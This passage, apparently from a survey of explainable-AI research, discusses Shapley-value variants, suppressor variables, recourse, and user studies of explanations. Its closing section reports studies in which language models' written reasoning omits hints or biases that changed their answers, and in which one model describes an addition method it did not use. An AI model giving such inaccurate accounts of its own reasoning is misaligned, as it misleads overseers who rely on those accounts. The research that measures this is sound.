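The two scores must add up to 1/2, the difference between the last row and the first. Under the interventional version, adding $y$ never changes the value, so $y$ gets 0 and $x$ gets 1/2. Under the conditional version, adding $y$ first raises the value by 1/2, because knowing $y$ reveals $x$, and adding it second changes nothing. Averaging the two orders gives $y$ a score of 1/4, the same as $x$. Sundararajan and Najmi found the same effect with $y^2$.

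Janzing and colleagues argue that the interventional version is correct for explaining a model. They distinguish a real feature, such as a person's savings, from the number entered into the program. The numbers cause the output, whatever the causal relations between the real features, so no other causal knowledge is necessary. The intervention is on the program's inputs and not on anybody's savings, so the name "interventional" can mislead. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with conditional values and used interventional ones as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues consider the approximation right and the definition wrong, and warn researchers against "improving" SHAP by estimating conditional values more closely.

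The main objection to interventional values is that they require running the model on combinations that never occur, such as $x=1$ with $y=0$. As with deletion tests, a trained network may respond erratically to such inputs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports that Aas, Jullum and Løland preferred conditional values in risk management for this reason. But to compute conditional values, someone has to model how the features are related. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) concludes that both choices cause serious problems.

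### An input that only corrects another

A suppressor variable is an input that improves a model's predictions even though it has no statistical relation to the outcome. In a constructed example, the outcome $z$ is 1 for loan applicants who will repay and −1 for those who will not. One measurement, $x_1=z+\eta$, is the outcome plus noise $\eta$, which is 1 or −1 with equal probability. A second measurement, $x_2=\eta$, is the noise alone. The model computes $x_1-x_2=z$ and is always right. The best possible accuracy is 75% with $x_1$ alone and 50% with $x_2$ alone, which is no better than guessing.

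Here are the Shapley values for two applicants who will both repay:

| Applicant's inputs $(x_1,x_2)$ | Interventional scores | Conditional scores |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2, −1 | 1, 0 |
| (0, −1) | 0, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 |

For the second applicant, the interventional scores give all the credit to the noise. That is accurate as a claim about the model, because replacing −1 with the average value of 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. But a loan officer would be wrong to conclude that the second instrument's reading is related to repayment. Conditional values do not reliably prevent this mistake, since they still give the noise half the credit.

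The example also shows that changing an input value differs from changing the real noise. Entering a different value for $x_2$ changes the output, but if the real noise had been different, both inputs would have shifted by the same amount and the output would have stayed the same. Neither change affects whether the applicant repays.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) describes a more realistic case. A disease may be related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a model may use age to determine whether a reading is unusually high. A doctor who saw a large score for age might look for an age-related cause that does not exist.

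*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives what common methods do in a similar problem with normally distributed noise. Gradients, LIME, Integrated Gradients, counterfactual explanations and both versions of SHAP all gave the suppressor some importance. Keeping only the top-ranked features would not help, because the suppressor's weight in the model can be more than twice that of the informative input. A few methods gave the suppressor exactly zero importance. One of them, Pattern, scores each input by its covariance with the model's output. All the successful methods used statistics from the training data as well as the model.

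Haufe and colleagues turn this into a requirement called the statistical association property. It allows a method to give a feature a non-zero score only if the feature and the outcome are statistically dependent. They consider the property necessary for diagnosing models, making scientific discoveries and choosing what to intervene on. Deletion tests don't check for it. Removing the suppressor makes predictions worse, so an explanation that gives the suppressor a high score will appear faithful.

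Such an explanation is more accurately described as a faithful answer to a different question. An engineer needs to know that the model will fail if the second instrument breaks, and a method with the statistical association property would not show that. Haufe and colleagues accept that a developer may want a list of every feature the model uses. The property can also exclude real causes. If an outcome occurs exactly when two independent coin flips match, each coin alone is unrelated to the outcome, so both would have to score zero even though together they determine it. Wilming and colleagues analysed only a linear problem, where this cannot happen, and called for work on non-linear ones.

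### Answering to the model or to the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between interventional and conditional Shapley values depends on the purpose of the explanation. Interventional values suit someone studying a particular model, and conditional values suit someone studying the process behind the data. Chen and colleagues tested this with one experiment for each purpose.

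The first used a logistic regression that predicted defaults on loans from a peer-to-peer lending site. For each applicant, the researchers ranked the features by Shapley value, set up to ten of them to their average in that order, and recorded how far the predicted risk fell. It fell much further with the interventional ranking. For a linear model this is almost guaranteed, because the interventional score of feature $i$ is

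$$\phi_i=\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i),$$

where $\beta_i$ is the feature's weight and $\mu_i$ its average. That is exactly the change that the test measures. The result supports interventional values for the claim that an input changed the output. It does not show that applicants could act on the ranking, since the experiment moved each feature separately and real applicants may be unable to.

The second experiment used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients. Chen and colleagues picked 40 genes at random and simulated a drug response as the sum of their activity plus noise. They then fitted a sparse linear model, which tends to use only one gene from a correlated group. Conditional values recovered more of the 40 genes than interventional values did, because they spread credit to correlated genes that the model had left out. Fitting a model that spreads its weights across correlated genes,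 and explaining it with interventional values, worked about as well. It also took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours.

The simulation gives only limited support for a claim about causes, because every cause was among the measured genes and the drug response had no effect on them. In real patients, an unmeasured cause could give a high conditional score to a gene that has no effect on the drug response. An explanation that is "true to the data" reflects correlations in the data, so a high score is a reason to run an experiment on a gene but cannot replace the experiment.

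Conditional values can also help find proxies. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths without body mass index, but body mass index still received a conditional score because it correlates with features the model used. An auditor could look for proxies of an excluded sensitive feature in the same way, although the researchers note that a simple correlation analysis would also work. The same score would be misleading as a reason for one person's prediction.

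*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice between versions of the Shapley value as a source of controversy. Chen and colleagues are right that the choice depends on the purpose, but choosing a version does not provide evidence about the world. *Feature salience* (2026) argues that the usual goals of explanation require knowing what causal role each feature plays in the process that produced the data, and that current attribution methods cannot supply this knowledge, so it has to come from another source.

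### Why a counterfactual may be poor advice

*Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) describes a bank that approves a loan if salary plus five times the account balance reaches $225,000. An applicant earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank, so her total is $200,000. Counterfactual explanations would tell her that the bank would have approved her loan if she had a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000, and both statements are true of the model.

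But suppose that people in her position save 30% of their salary. The effect of a raise takes three steps to work out:

1. Use her current figures to find what the general rule leaves unexplained. Thirty per cent of $75,000 is $22,500, so she has $2,500 more than the rule predicts.
2. Set her salary to a new value, such as $85,000.
3. Recalculate everything that depends on it. Her balance becomes $25,500 + $2,500 = $28,000, and her total is $85,000 + 5 × $28,000 = $225,000.

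A raise of $10,000 is therefore enough, not the $25,000 specified in the first counterfactual. Karimi and colleagues propose taking such effects into account and then searching for the action that requires the least effort, instead of the nearest profile that the model would accept.

Ignoring side effects can also produce advice that fails. In another of their examples, a model predicts a rice paddy's yield, and a counterfactual explanation suggests a higher site. Higher ground is colder, so the predicted yield may not improve after the move. Karimi and colleagues prove that changing only the features named in a counterfactual is generally guaranteed to work only if those features have no effect on any others. This problem is separate from the conflict between recourse and robustness that Fokkema and colleagues proved.

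Karimi and colleagues also tried their approach on German credit records. For one 32-year-old man, the nearest counterfactual required waiting six years. Their method recommended waiting one year and borrowing $800 less, which they scored as 42% less effort. Across 50 rejected applicants, the actions from counterfactual explanations required on average 39% more effort than theirs for a logistic regression and 65% more for a decision tree. These differences were calculated, not observed, since nobody followed the advice. They also depend on the researchers' assumptions about which features affect which, and on their use of linear regression to estimate the strength of those effects. Haufe and colleagues cite later work by Karimi and others showing that recourse in general requires complete knowledge of the causal equations, which observed data alone cannot provide.

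The lender also needs to know what kind of action the applicant has in mind. Borrowing from family would raise her balance without ending her habit of saving, whereas other actions replace whatever normally determines a feature, as when a farmer controls the temperature with a greenhouse. People can change some features only indirectly. They can't set their own credit score, for example, but paying off debts may raise it.

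Even successful advice may leave the real outcome unchanged. Lipton notes that people can improve their debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits while spending as before, which makes them no better able to repay. Haufe and colleagues similarly note that treating a symptom may lower a model's estimate of the disease while the disease continues. A lender that wants its advice to reduce defaults needs evidence for the second claim as well as the third.

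### Whether non-causal explanations are unfaithful

Calderon and Reichart (2024), in *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, write that establishing causality is essential for faithful explanations and that non-causal methods "often fail" to provide them. They attribute this to a theorem in Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*. The theorem is weaker than that. It concerns order-faithfulness, the requirement that a method rank two changes in the same order as their true effects:

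$$\mathbb{E}[S(f,C_1)]>\mathbb{E}[S(f,C_2)]\iff \mathrm{CaCE}_f(C_1)>\mathrm{CaCE}_f(C_2).$$

$S$ is the score that the method gives to a change, such as making the service in a restaurant review positive. $\mathrm{CaCE}_f$ is the average effect of that change on the output of the model $f$. Gat and colleagues prove that methods based on approximate counterfactuals meet the requirement if the approximations have the right effect on average. They also prove that any non-causal method, which they define as any function of the observed data, can fail. They start from any process that generates the data, add an unobserved confounder, and choose a model for which the true order is reversed while the method's scores stay the same.

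This shows that observed data alone cannot guarantee a correct ranking, but it doesn't show how often rankings are wrong in practice. Gat and colleagues say that non-causal methods can "occasionally" fall short. LIME may not fit their definition, because it runs the model on unobserved inputs.

Their experiments used restaurant reviews that people had rewritten to change one aspect, such as the food or the service, and measured how the change affected the ratings predicted by five language models. Each method had to estimate that effect without seeing the rewritten review. When a language model wrote a substitute, the average error was between 0.28 and 0.32. The best method that looked for a similar existing review had an error of 0.52, and picking a review at random among those with the desired change gave 0.66. The human rewrites served as the correct answer, so the test favours methods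 that edit text as people do. The results are still reasonable evidence that a good counterfactual is worth generating when the question concerns a concept rather than a single word.

Calderon and Reichart allow that correlations are sufficient for some purposes, such as finding hypotheses for a controlled experiment. A supplier who promises causal explanations could mean either of two measures. Gat and colleagues measure how the output changes when a concept changes in the process that produces the text, including any effects on other concepts unless the user holds those fixed. Janzing and colleagues measure how the output changes when only the model's input changes. If $y$ produced $x$ in the world and the model computed $f(x,y)=x$, then $y$ would have an effect on the output by the first measure and none by the second.

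## Testing whether people understand an explanation

An explanation can describe a model accurately and still leave its reader with a false belief. In the constructed lender example, an applicant with a steady income, savings and a long address history scores 6, and the Shapley values of the three inputs are 4, 1 and 1. A loan officer who sees these values might conclude that the applicant would score 5 if she moved house, which is enough for a loan. But the formula would give her 4, and the lender would refuse her. Asking the officer to predict the model's output would reveal this mistake, but a questionnaire would not, because the officer may have read the explanation correctly, found it sensible and liked the screen.

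### Five outcomes and how researchers measure them

Studies often merge outcomes that can come apart, as they do for this loan officer.

| Outcome | Meaning | Usual measures |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | The explanation convinces people | Ratings of how reasonable it looks; overlap with features that human annotators marked |
| Comprehensibility | People can follow what the explanation states | Questions about its content; reading time |
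| Informativeness | People learn something they need and did not already know | Better predictions of the model, or better decisions, than without the explanation |
| Satisfaction | People like using the explanation | Questionnaires about preference and usefulness |
| Trust | People are willing to rely on the system | Questionnaires; how often people accept right and wrong recommendations |

The officer's explanation was comprehensible, but it was not informative about the effect of moving house.

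Researchers can measure plausibility without recruiting new participants if annotators have already marked the parts of each input that they consider important. A common score, intersection over union, is the number of features that both the explanation and the annotator marked, divided by the number that either marked. If each marks four words of a review and they have three in common, the score is 3/5. Annotators would be unlikely to mark "Posting" as a sign of atheism in the newsgroup data, so the LIME explanation that exposed the classifier's fault would score badly.

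Trust causes the most confusion, because the word covers both an attitude and a behaviour. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a literature review, found that 24 of 33 assessments reported that explanations raised clinicians' trust or confidence. But some studies used trust scales, others questionnaires about accepting new technology, and others ratings of plausibility, so the 24 do not all report the same effect. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* surveyed 342 AI users in South Korea and found that those who reported better-calibrated trust also reported relying on AI more. The paper acknowledges that self-reports cannot show whether that reliance was appropriate. To judge that, researchers need to know when the AI was wrong and what people did in those cases.

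Several groups have tried to organise these measures. Donoso-Guzmán, Ooge and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Comprehensive Human-Centred Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI*, separate objectively measurable properties of the explanation itself, such as its size, from users' perceptions and experience of the system. Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, examined 82 user studies and still found no consensus on what to evaluate or how to define it. They note that most papers in the field measure understanding, trust and performance.

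### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim ordered the possible tests by how closely they resemble actual use:

- Application-grounded evaluation asks the intended users to do the real task, or part of it. To test a system that gives homework hints, for example, researchers would check whether students do better afterwards. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing the system's explanations with ones that people have written.
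- Human-grounded evaluation gives people, often without special training, a simpler task that keeps the essence of the real one.
- Functionally grounded evaluation involves no new experiments with people. It uses a stand-in for quality, such as the number of rules in an explanation, and makes most sense once experiments have shown that the stand-in matters to people.

At the middle level, Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest three tasks that measure different outcomes. In a forced choice, people pick the better of two explanations, which mainly shows what they find plausible or satisfying. In forward simulation, they see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they also see the output and say what would have to change to produce a different one. Both simulation tasks have correct answers, determined by the model, so they can detect misunderstandings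 that readers are unaware of.

The lender could test its explanations at all three levels. Counting the words in an explanation costs almost nothing, asking volunteers to predict the model's scores costs more, and having loan officers decide real or past applications costs the most. The savings are worthwhile only if the cheaper tests predict the results of the more realistic ones, a question Doshi-Velez and Kim left open.

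### What simulation tests have found

A badly designed simulation test is easy to pass. LIME displays the probability that the model assigned to its answer, so anyone asked to predict that answer can read it off the explanation. People can also score well by guessing the correct answer to the task, because a good model is usually right.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed their tests to prevent both. They recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics, and used two models, one that judged whether a sentence from a film review was positive and one that predicted from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000. The forward test had four steps:

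1. Participants studied 16 examples with the model's predictions but no explanations.
2. They predicted the model's output on 16 or 32 new inputs.
3. They studied the original 16 examples again, this time with explanations.
4. They predicted the output on the same new inputs again.

Any improvement between the second and fourth steps should therefore come from the explanations, apart from what people gain by seeing the examples and questions twice. The model was right on half of the test inputs, so guessing the true answer did not help. In the counterfactual test, participants saw an input and the model's output, then predicted the output for an edited version of the input. They did this first without an explanation of the original prediction and then with one.

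Hase and Bansal tested five methods: LIME; Anchor, which gives a short rule that nearly guarantees the prediction; a prototype method, which shows the most similar known case; a method that edits the input step by step until the prediction changes; and a combination of all four. Only two results were statistically significant. LIME raised accuracy on the census records by 11 percentage points, from an average of about 71% without explanations, and prototypes raised accuracy on the counterfactual tests by 9.5 points, from about 63%. The margins of error were almost as large as the gains. The two tables of results contain 20 comparisons, and at the usual significance threshold chance alone would produce about one significant result in 20, so both findings need to be replicated.

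A correct explanation may not help if its rule doesn't apply to the new input. In one failure, the model had judged "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" to be positive, and Anchor gave the word "bittersweet" as the condition for that judgement. The edited sentence replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", so the rule no longer applied and participants could not use it to predict the model's new judgement. The same explanation might have been useful for an edit that kept the word.

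Participants also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how well it showed why the system "thought what it did". The combined explanations received some of the highest ratings but did not clearly improve predictions. On the film reviews, an increase in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and 5.2 points. Hase and Bansal therefore did not find a link between ratings and accuracy that would support replacing a simulation test with ratings, although the range allows for a modest one.

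### Whether simulation predicts better decisions

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues asked whether people who can predict a model's output also use the model better. Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated apartment prices in New York with the help of a linear model. The model had either two inputs or eight, and its weights were shown to only some participants. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predicted prices, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

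People who saw the weights of the two-input model were the best at predicting their model's output. But they followed their model's predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-input model as a black box, although following them more closely would have helped. People with a model priced ordinary apartments more accurately than people without one, but less accurately than the model alone.

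The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom and did not adjust for the odd combination, so it priced the apartment far too high. People who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who could not. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that the visible weights distracted people from the apartment itself, and their later experiments suggest this too. When participants priced all the apartments before seeing the model, those shown the weights corrected its mistakes better than in the first two experiments. When a note on the screen pointed out that an apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of visible weights almost disappeared. If distraction was the problem, the remedy is to change the order of the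 task or the layout of the screen, since the explanation of the model was already complete and correct.

The two kinds of test can also give different results about which explanation is better. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) showed people photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether the fat content was above a given percentage. The AI was wrong a quarter of the time. One type of explanation showed four similar meals, and the other listed the ingredients the AI had recognized. In the first experiment, 183 people predicted what the AI would decide. In the second, 102 people judged the meals themselves, and 65 of them saw both the AI's recommendations and its explanations.

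| Measure | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI: correct answers | 64% | 64% |
| Predicting the AI: people who preferred it | 62% | 38% |
| Judging the meal: people who preferred it | 37% | 63% |
| Judging the meal: correct answers when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Judging the meal: correct answers when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

The simulation test found no difference in accuracy between explanations that showed similar meals and those that listed ingredients. In the realistic task, people who saw similar meals were much better at catching the AI's mistakes, but most people preferred and trusted the ingredient lists. The preference was reversed in the simulation test.

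Buçinca and colleagues suspect that mental effort explains the difference between the tests. People predicting what the AI will do have to study its explanation, whereas people judging a meal can skip an explanation that looks demanding and accept the recommendation. When the researchers asked 11 more people to think aloud while judging the meals, most preferred the similar meals, as in the simulation test. Thinking aloud may have made them pay more attention. If so, this common way of observing users can change how they use an explanation.

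Despite these experiments, simulation tests are still useful for an auditor who has to predict what a model will do, because they test that ability. But a supplier who wants to show that explanations improve loan decisions has to measure their effect on those decisions.

### Trust without discernment

Measuring acceptance alone would not be enough either. In a hypothetical example, an AI makes 100 yes/no recommendations to loan officers and is right in 80 cases. The officers accept 70% of both the right and the wrong recommendations without explanations, and 90% of both with explanations.

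| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted, out of 80 | 56 | 72 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted, out of 20 | 14 | 18 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 6 | 2 |
| Correct decisions, out of 100 | 62 | 74 |

The explanations have not made the officers better at telling good recommendations from bad ones, even though the accuracy of their decisions has risen by 12 percentage points and a survey would probably find that their trust had increased. Exactly 80% of the recommendations they accept are right, both before and after, which is the same as the AI's own rate. Their decisions have improved only because they reject fewer recommendations from an AI that is usually right. They would do better still, with 80 correct decisions, if they accepted every recommendation.

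In general, if the AI is right with probability $p$, and people accept right recommendations at a rate $a_R$ and wrong ones at a rate $a_W$, the share of correct yes/no decisions is

$$p\,a_R+(1-p)(1-a_W).$$

Discernment, defined as $a_R-a_W$, is zero in both columns. People improve on the AI only if they reject more wrong recommendations than right ones, but with explanations the officers reject eight right recommendations and two wrong ones.

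Accuracy also gives all mistakes equal weight. The explanations led officers to accept 16 more right recommendations and 4 more wrong ones. If accepting a wrong recommendation is more than four times as harmful as rejecting a right one, the explanations did more harm than good. A requirement should therefore include the acceptance rates for both right and wrong recommendations, and the harm caused by each kind of mistake.

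Many early successes of explanations came from experiments in which the AI was more accurate than the people it helped. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, people with an AI and its explanations 74.6%, and the AI alone 87.0%. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) collected this and similar results in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* and pointed out that removing the people would have improved the decisions in every case. They then ran experiments in which the AI was about as accurate as the participants, so that always following it would not be the best strategy.

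In one study, 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its recommendation and confidence, and some also saw explanations. On the beer reviews, people alone averaged 82% accuracy and the AI alone 84%. People with the AI's help reached 89% without explanations and 88% when highlighted words were added as an explanation, which is not a significant difference. The results were similar on the other two tasks, even with explanations written by an expert.

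The averages combined two opposite effects. Explaining the AI's answer tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right. When it was wrong, the same explanations made people less accurate on the beer reviews and the logic questions, though about 5% more accurate on the book reviews. People could easily spot most of the AI's mistakes on the book reviews, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that noticing them taught participants to rely on the AI less. Satisfaction again did not match performance. On the beer reviews, 70% of participants found the AI useful when it came with expert explanations that adapted to its confidence, compared with 57% when it showed only its confidence, but the explanations did not improve their decisions.

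The experiment in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found much the same with justifications written by a language model. Persuasive explanations increased people's reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones, and did not meaningfully improve accuracy. People also took longer over each decision, and their decision times varied more.

### What the meta-analyses add

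*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 33 experiments from 27 articles, all on classification tasks. People who had an AI with explanations did better than people who had no help by 0.52 standard deviations, but better than people who had the AI without explanations by only 0.09 (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.09 means the average person with explanations outperforms about 54% of people who had only the AI.

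Even that small gain may be an overestimate. Haag graded each study for risk of bias from sources such as unclear randomization or selective reporting. The gain from explanations was 0.28 in studies with a high risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.05 in those with a low risk, where it was not statistically significant. Haag found no significant differences between feature attributions, counterfactuals and examples. These results confirm the earlier experiments' findings on accuracy in classification tasks. They do not cover simulation tests, which Haag excluded, or explanations shown after a decision to help people learn.

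Explanations may help more when people can also learn from feedback. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, reanalysed 74 studies from a 2024 meta-analysis, which had found that people working with an AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave participants the right answer after each case. People who had explanations without this feedback did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. Those who had both did 0.30 better, although the uncertainty interval for that figure includes zero.

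The reanalysis gives a good reason to test feedback, but it cannot show that feedback made the explanations useful. None of the 74 studies varied feedback experimentally, so studies with and without it may differ in other ways. Berger and colleagues also compared people who saw the AI's explanations with the better of the person alone and the AI alone, not with people who saw the same AI without explanations. This matters because in experiments by Bansal and colleagues, where all participants received feedback after every case, those who saw explanations beat the AI, but so did those who saw none.

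The lender would have particular difficulty giving loan officers feedback, because an officer may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays and never finds out whether refused applicants would have repaid. Training officers on old loans with known outcomes would give them some practice in judging when the model is wrong, but those loans would not include any applicants the lender refused.

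Reviews of medical studies report more positive results. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports that decisions improved in 23 of 34 studies. In one, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9% with example-based explanations. In another, neurosurgical diagnosis improved from 82.5% to 88.5% with help from an AI that also showed SmoothGrad heatmaps, though this gain may come entirely from the AI's predictions. Many of the studies compare clinicians before and after they receive help, which mixes the effect of the predictions with that of the explanations. Counting positive studies also gives a tiny improvement the same weight as a large one.

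*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes a design that avoids the first problem by revealing the prediction and the explanation at separate stages of the same decision, so researchers can see what each one changes. The paper also recommends measuring how often people recover from the AI's errors, as well as their confidence and trust. Evaluations should also measure time and effort. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, which reviews 20 papers on explainability, reports that explanations sometimes raised trust, but some slowed people down, and showing several types at once increased mental effort.

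### How often anyone tests with people

Most papers on explanation methods do not test whether people understand the explanations. Of the 617 papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues reviewed, 77% proposed a new method and 56% claimed to test faithfulness, but only 11% included a user study. These percentages are approximate because they come from a language model's answers about the papers, and the researchers agreed with 88% of the 25 answers they checked by hand. Nauta and colleagues found user studies in one in five papers that introduced a method between 2014 and 2020. The two reviews cover different conferences and types of paper, so the difference does not prove that user studies have become less common. Moshkovitz and colleagues also left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common.

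Their survey of 34 researchers and practitioners had similar results. Increasing trust was a goal for 58.8%, but only 11.8% had run a user study. More of them, 44.1%, compared explanations with expert knowledge, which tests plausibility. Another question found that 44.1% had trouble explaining the results to end users. Yet 44.1% reported that explanations had helped significantly, and another 32.4% said moderately. These are satisfaction ratings from people who chose to answer a survey about explanations. Moshkovitz and colleagues mention earlier evidence that practitioners can be enthusiastic about explanations they have misunderstood.

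Nauta and colleagues list several good reasons for avoiding user studies. The studies are expensive, other researchers can rarely replicate them, and online platforms often pay participants poorly. Some critics add that users favour simple explanations that match their expectations, which penalizes methods that describe a complicated model truthfully. This objection is strong against ratings but weaker against simulation tests, in which people use an explanation to predict the model's output. An explanation that only matches their expectations will lead them to wrong predictions whenever the model does something unexpected.

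### Whether plausibility should be a requirement

The same objection is central to a dispute about plausibility. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023) recommends abandoning plausibility as a criterion for judging or improving explanation methods. The paper notes that, of the 181 papers in Nauta and colleagues' review that evaluated a new method quantitatively, 68 measured plausibility, more than measured any other property.

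It assumes that explanations are already reasonably faithful to the model. Like Jacovi and Goldberg, it argues against judging explanations by comparing them with human-annotated reasons, because models and people decide differently. It also argues that plausibility is a poor measure of understanding, because people can understand an explanation without finding it convincing.

The most serious argument is that a method chosen for its plausibility will tend to give convincing explanations even for wrong predictions, which every model makes. People then accept individual decisions they should have questioned, and may lose trust in the whole system when they learn of the mistakes. Explanations can also be designed to mislead. The paper cites an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which misleading explanations increased 47 law students' trust in an unfair model for bail decisions.

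Moshkovitz and colleagues, however, hold that explanations are valuable only if the people who deal with them can understand and act on them. A perfectly faithful printout of a network's parameters would fail that test. This is a good reason to require comprehensibility and informativeness, but not plausibility, since the explanation of the newsgroup classifier was useful because it looked wrong.

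That case also suggests a better use for plausibility, as a warning sign. In a second constructed example, the AI is again right in 80 of 100 yes/no cases, and officers accept a recommendation only if its explanation convinces them. Method A produces convincing explanations for 95% of all recommendations, whether right or wrong. Method B does so for 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Method A is more plausible on average (95% against 78%), but officers using it accept 76 right recommendations and reject 1 wrong one. That makes 77 correct decisions, fewer than the 80 they would make by accepting every recommendation. With method B, they accept 72 right recommendations and reject 14 wrong ones, which makes 86 correct decisions.

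*Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* accepts this use, treating plausibility as an intermediate step and recommending a stronger link between how convincing an explanation is and how good the decision is. Random highlights like those in Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system could meet that goal by helping people decide, yet reveal nothing about the model's reasoning. A lender that only wants officers to catch mistakes could show them a well-calibrated confidence score instead of an explanation. If it also wants them to know why the model reached its answer, it has to test faithfulness separately.

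## Applying the tests to large language models

Anyone can get an explanation from a large language model by asking it to write one. Calderon and Reichart classified about 2,000 papers on explaining language-processing models. Of the papers from outside language-processing research, nearly half used explanations in ordinary language, and few examined a model's internal components. Machine learning researchers have different priorities. Of the 617 papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues reviewed, 31% concerned concept-based explanations and 19% concerned mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a network.

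A model can write its explanation before or after its answer. Only an explanation written first, such as the step-by-step reasoning called a chain of thought, can affect the answer, because the model generates each word from the text so far. *A Taxonomy for Design and Evaluation of Prompt-Based Natural Language Explanations* (Nejadgholi, Omidyeganeh and colleagues, 2025) also separates explanations addressed to a user from raw reasoning. A requirement that "the model's explanations" be faithful should specify which of these texts it covers.

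### Why training favours plausible text

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of human writing, which includes many worked solutions and justifications. Developers then usually train it further on people's ratings of its responses. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) attributes the plausibility of the model's explanations largely to these two stages. Neither stage compares an explanation with the computation that produced the answer. If two explanations are equally convincing but only one accurately describes that computation, a rater cannot tell which one. The model may still learn to write faithful explanations, but this training does not ensure that it will.

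*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The model combined features for addition with stored patterns, such as one for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When asked how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding digit by digit and carrying. A teacher would accept that explanation, but it left out the stored patterns.

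Many researchers rely on chain-of-thought text anyway. Barez and colleagues had a language model classify 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought reasoning from 2024 and 2025. In 21.7% of them, a central claim depended on the reasoning being a true account of the model's computation. The same was true of 14 of the 35 medical papers.

### Planting a hint

One way to test a written explanation is to influence the answer and check whether the text mentions the influence:

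1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that favours a different option, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B".
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Calculate the share of those cases in which the text acknowledges the hint.

In an early version of the test, from 2023, Turpin and colleagues rearranged the answer options in the prompt's example questions so that the correct one was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that position for the new question, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. According to Barez and colleagues, the models' explanations never mentioned the pattern.

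In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues gave six kinds of hint to models trained to reason at length. Their paper, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, found that when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that included it, so length does not indicate that the reasoning is faithful.

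*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight models. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The model's family and training method predicted the rate better than its size did. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers, so people who read only the answers would miss most of them.

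These rates also depend on what counts as an acknowledgement. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 cases:

| Classifier | Cases counted as faithful | Rate for hints that gave someone's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 74.4% | 96.8% |
| Keyword search, then a panel of three language models | 82.6% | 97.3% |
| One language model, asked whether the hint was a reason for the answer | 69.7% | 53.9% |

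A text that mentions the professor's view and then argues for B on other grounds passes a keyword search, but it does not present that view as a reason. The choice of classifier also changed the models' ranking. Qwen3.5-27B came first with the panel and seventh with the single judge. Comparing a supplier's 80% with a competitor's 60% is therefore meaningless unless both used the same classifier, hints and questions.

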